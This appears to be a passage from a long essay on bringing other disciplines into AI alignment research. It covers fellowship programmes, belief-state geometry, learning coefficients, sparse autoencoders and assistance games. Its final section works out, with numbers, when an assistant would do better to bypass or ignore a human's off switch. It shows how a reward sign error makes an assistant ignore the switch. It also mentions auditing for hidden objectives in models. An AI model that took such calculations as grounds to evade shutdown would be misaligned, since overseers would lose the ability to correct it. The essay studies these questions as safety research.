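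They partly blame academic careers, which gave fellows a reason to aim for journal papers instead of quicker forum posts. The complaint about speed is fair, but a forum post mostly reaches people in alignment, while a neuroscientist reviewing a paper may spot a mistake about neuroscience that no alignment researcher would notice.

Fellows had less success with work on current machine-learning systems, which people in the field call "prosaic alignment". About half of the projects dealt instead with general questions about agency, complex systems and minds. These went fairly smoothly, and roughly half of them gained momentum, because philosophers and complexity scientists already discuss such questions in similar terms. Five fellows tried to apply their fields to the foundations of prosaic alignment. Their results were more uneven, and their mentors were less enthusiastic. The projects that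 succeeded were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

The organisers gave evolutionary theory as an example of the difficulty. A biologist who wants to apply it to training has to decide what corresponds to a gene, an organism or an offspring. There may be no good answer, since training usually adjusts one network instead of selecting among many that reproduce. Maynard Smith solved a similar problem when he brought game theory into biology by replacing rational choice with natural selection, but he already knew biology well, whereas a biologist who arrives in June has until September to learn the new field.

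Five fellows are too few to prove much, though the result is consistent with the pivot penalty. It also makes the cohort hard to assess. The fellows who had the most trouble were those working on current systems, who could have tested their ideas on a trained network. The projects that went more smoothly were on subjects with no quick test, and the organisers described those projects' benefit to alignment as mostly indirect.

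Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, and eight of those said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. Even if all four who did not answer were dissatisfied, 57% of mentors would still have been satisfied. But participants in the Buffalo trial were also satisfied, and the trial found no clear benefit.

### More senior fellows and a narrower range of topics

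The next two cohorts were smaller and more experienced.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Place | Mostly remote, with an optional office in Prague | Remote at first, then six weeks together in Prague | Three months together in London |
| Shortcomings the organisers reported | Few written results; weak transfer to current machine learning; few social theorists | Most projects drew on natural, not social, systems | Too little technical help with experiments; weak cohesion; topics out of balance |

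Nora and Dusan (2024) report in *Retrospective* that the 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than the first cohort. Most had a doctorate or were finishing one. Fellows now had to submit reports at the start, middle and end of the summer, and they presented their projects at a public symposium. The two organisers were considerably happier with the research than in 2022, and credited the reports with some of the improvement.

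They also described the fellowship as "centrally a talent intervention", meaning that its main purpose was to bring people into the field. The first cohort's organisers had also wanted to recruit people, but had listed a flow of insights from other disciplines first. A programme can recruit well without transferring much from other disciplines. One fellow in 2023 learned that some methods from computational neuroscience "might not translate to anything useful in interpretability". That result is useful if the fellow publishes it, because it can keep another neuroscientist from spending a summer on the same methods, but it would look like a failure if the programme were judged only by its successful transfers.

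By 2024, more of the projects dealt with present-day AI models, and several examined how those models work internally. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS quotes one mentor who called an interpretability result "a 70th percentile paper". The organisers wrote that the programme's usual strength was its variety of research directions and that future cohorts needed a better balance.

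The loss of variety probably came in part from fixing the problems of 2022. If fellows who already know machine learning do better, organisers will choose more of them, and those fellows will need less help. But they are also more like the people already in alignment, so they are less likely to bring something the field lacks. A longer fellowship might ease this conflict by giving a political theorist time to learn how neural networks work, though it would cost more per person.

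PIBBSS (2026) kept its invitation broad, asking linguists, ecologists and humanities scholars, as well as mathematicians and physicists, to apply for the first southern-hemisphere cohort. That cohort of about 20 is now working in Cape Town until February 2027. The London fellowship ran from June to September 2026, with a stipend of $4,000 a month plus help with housing, according to PrincInt.

PrincInt's other work is much narrower. In *Call for Collaboration*, it sought affiliates to find out which parts of renormalisation theory are useful for understanding AI. Renormalisation is a set of methods in physics for describing a system at larger and larger scales while dropping details that stop mattering. Several of PrincInt's affiliates now lead PIRAMID, an in-house division announced in *Introducing PIRAMID* that applies statistical physics to interpretability. Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist,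 runs the team that builds artificial data sets for checking interpretability tools. PrincInt also offers newcomers two-year mathematics posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto.

Yale's Institute of Human Relations also moved from many disciplines to one main theory, with poor results. PrincInt's choice is less risky in one respect, because researchers can try an interpretability tool on a trained network in months. PIRAMID has set targets for the next 6 to 12 months and expects to revise some of its bets. Outside physicists have also joined the work. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from universities in London, Utrecht and Barcelona. They are still collaborators, so their involvement is not yet a lasting transfer.

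### Tracing individual projects

Over 73 people had completed the fellowship by mid-2026, and some went on to Anthropic, Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. These jobs are good evidence that the fellowship recruits people into the field, but only weak evidence that they apply their original disciplines there, since an employer may value a neuroscientist's programming or general ability and have no use for neuroscience.

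Gabriel Weil's 2023 project shows more clearly what a transfer could look like. Weil, a law professor, applied tort law to AI risk. Tort law makes people pay for harm they cause, but it works badly for a catastrophe in its ordinary form, because no company could pay for one and courts might no longer exist to enforce payment. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an accident causes $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion. Punitive damages of $50 million would make the developer take the larger risk into account in advance.

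Weil's published framework keeps the source field's calculation, so it is more than a metaphor. Whether it lasts depends on judges and legislators, who would need some way to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. It is a tool for governing developers and does not change how an AI system behaves, even if organisers count it as a contribution to alignment.

Cecilia Wood, an economist in the same cohort, studied agents that can change their own goals. Her LSE page, *Cecilia Wood*, describes her as a doctoral student who applies economic theory to AI security. Her page on the Alignment Forum, where researchers post alignment work, lists UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), a set of questions for other economists. So at least one fellow kept using the methods of economics and helped invite other economists into the field. This is probably the best outcome one could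 expect from the fellowship within two years, although the questions still need answers.

Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability in 2024. Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components, only a few of which are active at once, and found that some components appear together far more often than chance would predict. The organisers say Clarke's scientific background brought rigour to the work. The project is a clear case of successful recruitment, but its tool came from interpretability, and it used no biomedical framework.

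Other projects depended more on their source fields. Aron Vallinder used ideas from the study of cultural evolution to examine how groups of language models come to cooperate, and a conference on software agents accepted a short version of the paper. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, ran experiments to see whether groups of models develop abilities that a single stronger model lacks. Asking that question doesn't require knowledge of ants, so the comparison is only a metaphor unless findings about ants can be used to predict which abilities appear, or at what group size.

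### Grants, mathematics courses and a closed institute

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that did not ask researchers to join a cohort. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas, including information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute says it wrote "discipline-specific questions" and advises readers to skip to their own subject. An economist can therefore start from a problem in familiar terms and stay in an economics department, where colleagues can check the economics.

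The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could include computing time and advice from the institute's researchers. One went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a physics-derived training algorithm whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

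These grants resemble Warren Weaver's, but his programme ran for almost two decades. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round for that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now writes on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This change is a problem for anyone who turned down other work to prepare an application.

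Iliad, which recruits mathematicians, started with a six-week residency in London in January 2026, run jointly with PIBBSS. PIBBSS and Iliad's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) asks each participant to finish with a research proposal and promises help raising money for another 6 to 24 months. Judging the residency by whether participants get that money would mostly measure whether funders like their proposals.

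Iliad's *Announcement* describes the residency as a pilot and introduces two programmes to replace it, a month-long course and a three-month fellowship run with PrincInt. The split makes sense, since a lack of background in machine learning had held back fellows in 2022. Iliad selects applicants on "estimated mathematical strength" (*Announcing*, 2026), so it is relying on depth in one discipline. By the end of 2026 it had added cohorts starting in October, November and December because "Timelines are short" (Iliad, 2026). Expecting very capable AI soon is a reason to hurry, but Iliad expanded within a year of its pilot, long before it could know whether the pilot's proposals had led to good research.

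The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, a subject that draws heavily on game theory. It supported a three-month fellowship for 10 researchers in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. According to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about 1 in 100 applicants got a place, and the local organisers followed PIBBSS's method. The format has therefore spread to another organisation, although PrincInt was a partner. The organisers announced "phenomenal outcomes", but they did so within two months of the closing event.

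The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists worked there on large risks to humanity, including AI. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to interrupt a machine while it is learning. A system that loses rewards whenever someone interrupts it might learn to avoid interruption. In 2016 they proved that under certain conditions one widely used learning algorithm does not learn to do this, and showed how to modify another so that it doesn't either.

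According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Its AI governance research group had already become an independent organisation. The closure is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the institute's ideas, but it does fit what Hollingsworth found about the freedom to hire.

The Santa Fe Institute's AI project draws on many of the same disciplines as PIBBSS, but it aims to improve AI through a better understanding of natural intelligence. Melanie Mitchell and Melanie Moses lead it, with funding from the National Science Foundation. The Santa Fe Institute's *Artificial intelligence* describes many methods inspired by nature as relying on "an outdated and shallow understanding" of it, which is a reasonable warning for alignment too. The page's description of AI as good only in narrow domains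 is now out of date. Better theories of intelligence might help alignment researchers predict what a model will do, but they could equally help developers build more capable models that are no easier to control.

### Records that would separate recruitment from transfer

People who apply for an alignment fellowship are already interested in alignment, and the field has grown quickly since 2022, so some of them would have entered it without the fellowship. Organisers could estimate how many by checking whether the applicants they nearly accepted went on to work in alignment. PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people for its 20 places in 2022, and the Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, so both could do this.

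Suppose that three years after a fellowship, 15 of its 20 fellows work on alignment, and so do 10 of 20 rejected finalists. The fellowship would then account for about five of the fellows' moves into alignment, not 15. Even five might be an overestimate, because the organisers presumably chose the applicants who were most likely to succeed. A lottery among equally good finalists would remove that problem.

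Counting careers in this way would measure only recruitment. To tell whether a method transferred, an outsider would need a record, written before each project begins, of which method the fellow is borrowing, what it should predict or improve, and which simpler method it has to beat. The 2023 fellows already wrote reports at the start of the summer on their goals and how their projects might fail. If PIBBSS published those reports alongside the final results, including those of abandoned projects, readers could see how often a borrowed idea did what its user expected. A specialist from the source field should also read the final paper, since the mentor is usually not qualified to judge the parts that draw on that field.

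The last step is to look for people who rely on the borrowed method but were never fellows, mentors or employees. This search may show that a fellow who returned to a law school produced a framework others use, and that one with a senior job at an AI company did not. A survey at the end of the summer is much too early to detect this kind of use. The organisers could start with the first PIBBSS fellows, who finished more than four years ago.

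## Mathematics and neuroscience tested on trained neural networks

Computational mechanics comes from physics, singular learning theory from statistics, and sparse coding from neuroscience. Researchers can test the claims of all three inside a trained network, and have now tried each of them on language models.

### Computational mechanics and belief states

In the 1980s the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young wanted to know how much an observer has to remember about a chaotic system's past to predict its future as well as possible. They grouped together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions, so the observer only has to remember which group the past belongs to. Crutchfield later developed this idea partly at the Santa Fe Institute. A fair coin has one group, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one, while a light that alternates between on and off has two,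 because the prediction depends on whether the light was last on or off.

Prediction is harder if the system has states that the observer can't see. Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each step it prints a letter, which matches its state with probability 0.8, and then keeps the same state with probability 0.9. An observer with no other information starts by giving state A a probability of 0.5. If the machine prints an A, Bayes' rule gives a new probability:

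0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The machine may then switch states, so the probability that it is in state A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second A raises this to 0.92, while a B lowers it to 0.42. Researchers call such a list of probabilities a "belief state", but the term implies nothing about what a network thinks.

A belief state is a point on a line if there are two hidden states, and a point in a triangle if there are three, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Each new letter moves the point by a fixed rule, so a theorist can plot every reachable point before anyone trains a network. For some processes the plot is a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

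*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for these patterns in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Two of the five authors were affiliated with PIBBSS, and two others had published on computational mechanics with Crutchfield. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

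The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter from a process with three hidden states, showing it only the letters. They then used linear regression to find the plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the belief states they had calculated. In that plane, the network's activity formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables can find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a single point. The pattern was also missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shuffling test for larger models.

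The fractal alone doesn't show that the network stores belief states rather than just forecasts of the next letter. Each belief state in this process goes with a different forecast, so a network that stored only forecasts would produce much the same picture. A second process provided a better test. It generates two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first digit doesn't help to predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between forecasts.

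This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the residual stream from all layers. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without storing belief states in a form that linear regression can find. The theory therefore explains what information an ideal predictor needs, but not why trained transformers store it in a way that regression can find.

### Belief states in richer data

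The first experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the network's activity shrank to about ten dimensions. The researchers then made the processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately was somewhat less accurate. The networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later.

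*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses the theory to interpret attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, as a way of assembling belief states. It goes beyond finding these states to address how the network computes them.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models instead of toy networks in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of these processes themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. After enough letters, linear regression recovered the belief states with R² values from 0.83 to 0.99.

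They also replaced the belief state in a model's activity with a different one. The model's forecasts moved towards those the inserted belief state implied, and a random belief state had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence than a regression, because it shows the model uses the information. However, every belief state contains a forecast for the next letter, and that part alone might have caused the change. Regressions also gave fairly high R² values on sequences with little or no memory of earlier letters, so a high value on its own does not prove much.

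Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known one. While a language model wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. A smaller model trained on this text tracked the planted variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of following the ring, still reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction in recent words, and only a little from learning how the direction changes.

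In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for belief states that nobody had deliberately built into it, and found 13 candidate groups of components. In five of them, the whole group predicted the next token better than its best single member, which was not true of any of the three random groups tested. An experiment that changed the model's activity supported only one of the five, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

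Another difficulty is that computational mechanics describes an ideal predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that it therefore does not predict how a network will handle sequences held out of its training. This is a serious gap because alignment researchers care a great deal about unfamiliar situations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to interacting agents, which is closer to how people now use language models.

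### Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

Neural networks break an assumption often made in classical statistics, that changing any of a model's parameters changes its predictions. If a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, only the product matters, so u = 2 and v = 3 give the same output as u = 1 and v = 6. Counting parameters therefore overstates how complex the network is. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to build a theory for such "singular" models. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), statisticians use his theory to choose between models.

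The theory replaces the number of parameters with a "learning coefficient", which depends on how many nearby settings of the weights are almost as good as the best one. For example, if a network has a single weight, w, and its loss (a measure of its error) is w², the loss stays below a small tolerance, ε, when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4).

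| Tolerance, ε | Length of range if the loss is w² | Length of range if the loss is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. The w⁴ valley has a flatter bottom, so its range shrinks more slowly and its coefficient is lower. With many weights, mathematicians measure a volume instead of a length. A weight that the data determine in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing.

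Watanabe's free energy formula shows why this matters. For a group of similar solutions, it gives approximately:

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, λ is the learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible weights, favours the solutions with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 2, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5:

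| Training examples | F for the simple solution | F for the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 123.8 | 134.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,118.4 | 1,046.1 |

The preference switches at about 2,300 examples, so the theory predicts that learning can happen in sudden steps. This interests alignment researchers because a dangerous ability might appear in such a step. But the formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single set of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, acknowledge this difference and treat the connection as an analogy.

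### Learning coefficients measured during training

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) acknowledges that the coefficient cannot realistically be calculated exactly in a large network. Researchers instead estimate it by making many small random changes to the trained weights, favoring changes that keep the loss low. They then multiply the average rise in loss by τ, the strength of that preference. For a loss of w², the average rise is 1/(2τ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4τ), so the estimate is 1/4. In a real network, an extra term keeps the changed weights close to the trained ones.

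Hoogland and colleagues applied this method throughout the training of two small transformers, one of them a language model with about 3 million weights. The estimate levelled off briefly between rises and falls, and they used these plateaus to divide the language model's training into five stages. They then looked for changes in what the model could do and found that it first learned which tokens often follow each other, then longer phrases. Later it formed an "induction circuit", which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For instance, if "Potter" followed "Harry" once, the circuit predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

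Most of the stages matched a change of this kind, and training runs from other random starting points gave similar divisions. In the second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships, standard measures of curvature showed the boundaries less clearly. But the coefficient only indicated when something was changing. The researchers had to use other methods to identify the change, and they looked for it after drawing the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. The estimate also fell in some stages, whereas in the simplest version of the theory, networks gain accuracy by becoming more complex.

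Other researchers have used a refined version of the coefficient to study how parts of a transformer specialise, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to training by reward. *Patterning* (2026) tries to put the theory to practical use. When several algorithms fit the training data equally well, the theory favours the one with the lowest coefficient, so a developer who could influence the coefficients might be able to choose which algorithm a network learns. This would be valuable for alignment because two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards.

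All these uses depend on the estimates, which are easy to get wrong. The coefficient can't be negative, but *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports some negative estimates, which arose when the random changes led to a different solution with a lower loss. Smaller steps reduce the problem but take longer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the common remedy of trying many step sizes and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the fast method isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, though it agreed with a slower, standard method on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each.

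The most thorough test on a larger model is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 released snapshots from its training. With the usual settings, the random changes used for the estimate moved each weight by several times its own size, so the estimate no longer described the trained model. When the changes were restrained enough to preserve the model's predictions, the estimate reflected little except the restraint.

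They therefore designed a more careful measurement and compared it with the effect of removing each of the model's 144 components. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. Between neighbouring snapshots, changes in curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in how much each component mattered. Much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, as one would expect if every component changed faster in some periods than in others. Curvature is also a standard quantity that researchers can measure without Watanabe's theory. Other measures in the study did distinguish between components, including a count of how many directions the data constrain. So the theory may add something at this scale, but the evidence comes from one task, which the model got right only about 60% of the time.

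### From a model of vision to sparse autoencoders

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why many cells in the brain's first visual area respond to short edges at a particular angle. They wrote a program that rebuilt small patches of nature photographs by adding together patterns from a set, and let the program learn the patterns. It tried to minimise

(error in the rebuilt patch) + c × (total strength of the patterns used)

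where c is a constant. The second term makes it costly to use many patterns at once, so each patch ends up with a "sparse" description that uses only a few. The patterns the program learned looked like the edges that the brain cells respond to, although nobody had told it to look for edges.

Mathematicians including Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed compressed sensing in the 2000s. If a signal has n possible parts but only k are present at a time, compressed sensing can usually recover it from a number of measurements roughly proportional to k log(n/k), which may be far smaller than n. Medical scanners use this to make images from less data.

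Interpretability researchers brought the two ideas together. They had found that many neurons in artificial networks respond to unrelated things, and proposed that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept an overlapping pattern of activity, which they call "superposition". For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the others gives −0.5, which the network can round up to zero. When two concepts are present, each of their readings falls to 0.5, so the scheme works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning they rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a tiny network to store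 400 features with only 30 neurons.

If superposition is common, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study, so Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the overlapping concepts. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a large set of components, with a penalty for using many at once. Olshausen and Field used almost the same trade-off, with pixels in place of network activity. The autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 components from a layer of 512 neurons. Some of these components corresponded to DNA sequences and legal language. A person who rated both without knowing which was which found the components much easier to interpret than the neurons.

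Sparse autoencoders became very popular, but they lose information when they reconstruct a model's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that a language model running on the reconstructed activations usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the loss in a way that made it look much smaller.

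In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including types absent from the training examples. Detectors that used a few autoencoder components did worse on the new types than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. Training autoencoders specially on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders but kept them as one of its tools.

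The linear probe had the advantage of labelled examples, which it wouldn't have in an investigation with no known target. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. But those three could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

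### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether researchers had needed to look beyond neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder components. The debate intensified in October, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence for superposition had been a mistake.

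Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence, which included a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that in a modern language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons.

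The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but a generous judge could connect almost any two things with enough such steps.

Predictions are more convincing than such judgments. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was 95% accurate, though the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than similar text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

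That sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. Explaining a larger model's output therefore involves examining more neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

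Other critics objected to Cammarata's optimism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's evidence, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still understand little about how millions of them work together.

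The best independent evidence comes from Anthropic. In most earlier work, researchers looked only at what makes a neuron respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. A neuron always pushes the output along the same line, so a neuron shared by two unrelated concepts should often push towards both at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

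Superposition could still explain part of what happens in language models, but it no longer looks like a good reason to ignore neurons. The idea from neuroscience has held up best. Olshausen and Field thought of the brain's own cells as the sparse units, and the new results suggest that a network's neurons may be sparse and readable too. The idea from compressed sensing, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, has weaker support than it had in 2023.

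### Advance predictions, tools and safety tasks

Computational mechanics has the best record of prediction. Researchers using it calculated an intricate shape before they looked inside the network, where they could easily have found something else. Singular learning theory predicted that training might proceed in stages, but not when the stages would occur or what the network would learn in them. Superposition is a bolder claim about real networks, and its best-known examples may have been misinterpreted.

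The methods rank differently when judged by their usefulness to other people. Researchers at many laboratories have trained sparse autoencoders, and they often share them. Levinson, for instance, used a public set to look for belief states, and Jerpelea used another to plant the hidden variable. Fewer people use learning coefficients, though they include Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were not among the theory's early advocates. Belief-state methods work best when someone already knows the hidden process, which limits their usefulness to others.

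None of the three has yet clearly outperformed the best simple method on a safety task. The work on neurons, which grew out of the argument over superposition, has come closest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what they respond to and what they add to the output, then tested them on several practical problems. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

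Neurons were more useful when an investigator didn't know what to look for. They helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. They also helped explain a weakness in "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget dangerous information, such as information about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might be able to recover it. A developer who checked only the model's answers could easily miss this.

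## Economics, voting theory and complexity theory applied to human oversight of AI

Interpretability can help a developer find out what a model does, but it can't settle what the model ought to do or how a person should check work too difficult to follow. For these questions, alignment researchers have turned to fields that study how people delegate tasks, write contracts, vote and check proofs. Much of what they borrowed came with theorems that hold only under certain assumptions, and researchers often didn't test those assumptions on real AI models until years later.

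### Assistance games and the off switch

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, a score that is supposed to represent what they want. In an assistance game, the system and a human player share a reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the system has to infer the goal from what the human does. Assistance games combine game theory with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

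*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this framework to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a machine considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

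Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows the actual value, while the assistant knows only the probabilities.

| Assistant's choice | Good action (0.6) | Bad action (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human stops an action only when it would do harm, deferring to the human is never worse for the assistant than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the assistant assigns some probability to the action being beneficial and some to it being harmful. The proof closely follows an older result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average. Here the information is the human's choice of whether to stop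 the action. If the switch went off at random, the assistant would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to wait.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, the average value of deferring is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is less than 0 when e is above 3/7, so if the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the assistant does better to switch itself off. A confident assistant tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 2% is enough for it to bypass the human.

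An AI system sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out systematic mistakes such as those prospect theory describes. They also found that a developer can't ensure that a system accepts being switched off simply by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

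### Wrong beliefs and private information

Uncertainty protects people only if the truth is among the possibilities that the assistant considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that the assistant can ignore the off switch when it isn't. If a programmer's sign error makes the assistant in the example above count the bad outcome as +20, it expects an average of 14 from acting and considers no case in which the human would have a good reason to stop it. It therefore ignores the switch, even though the true average is still −2.

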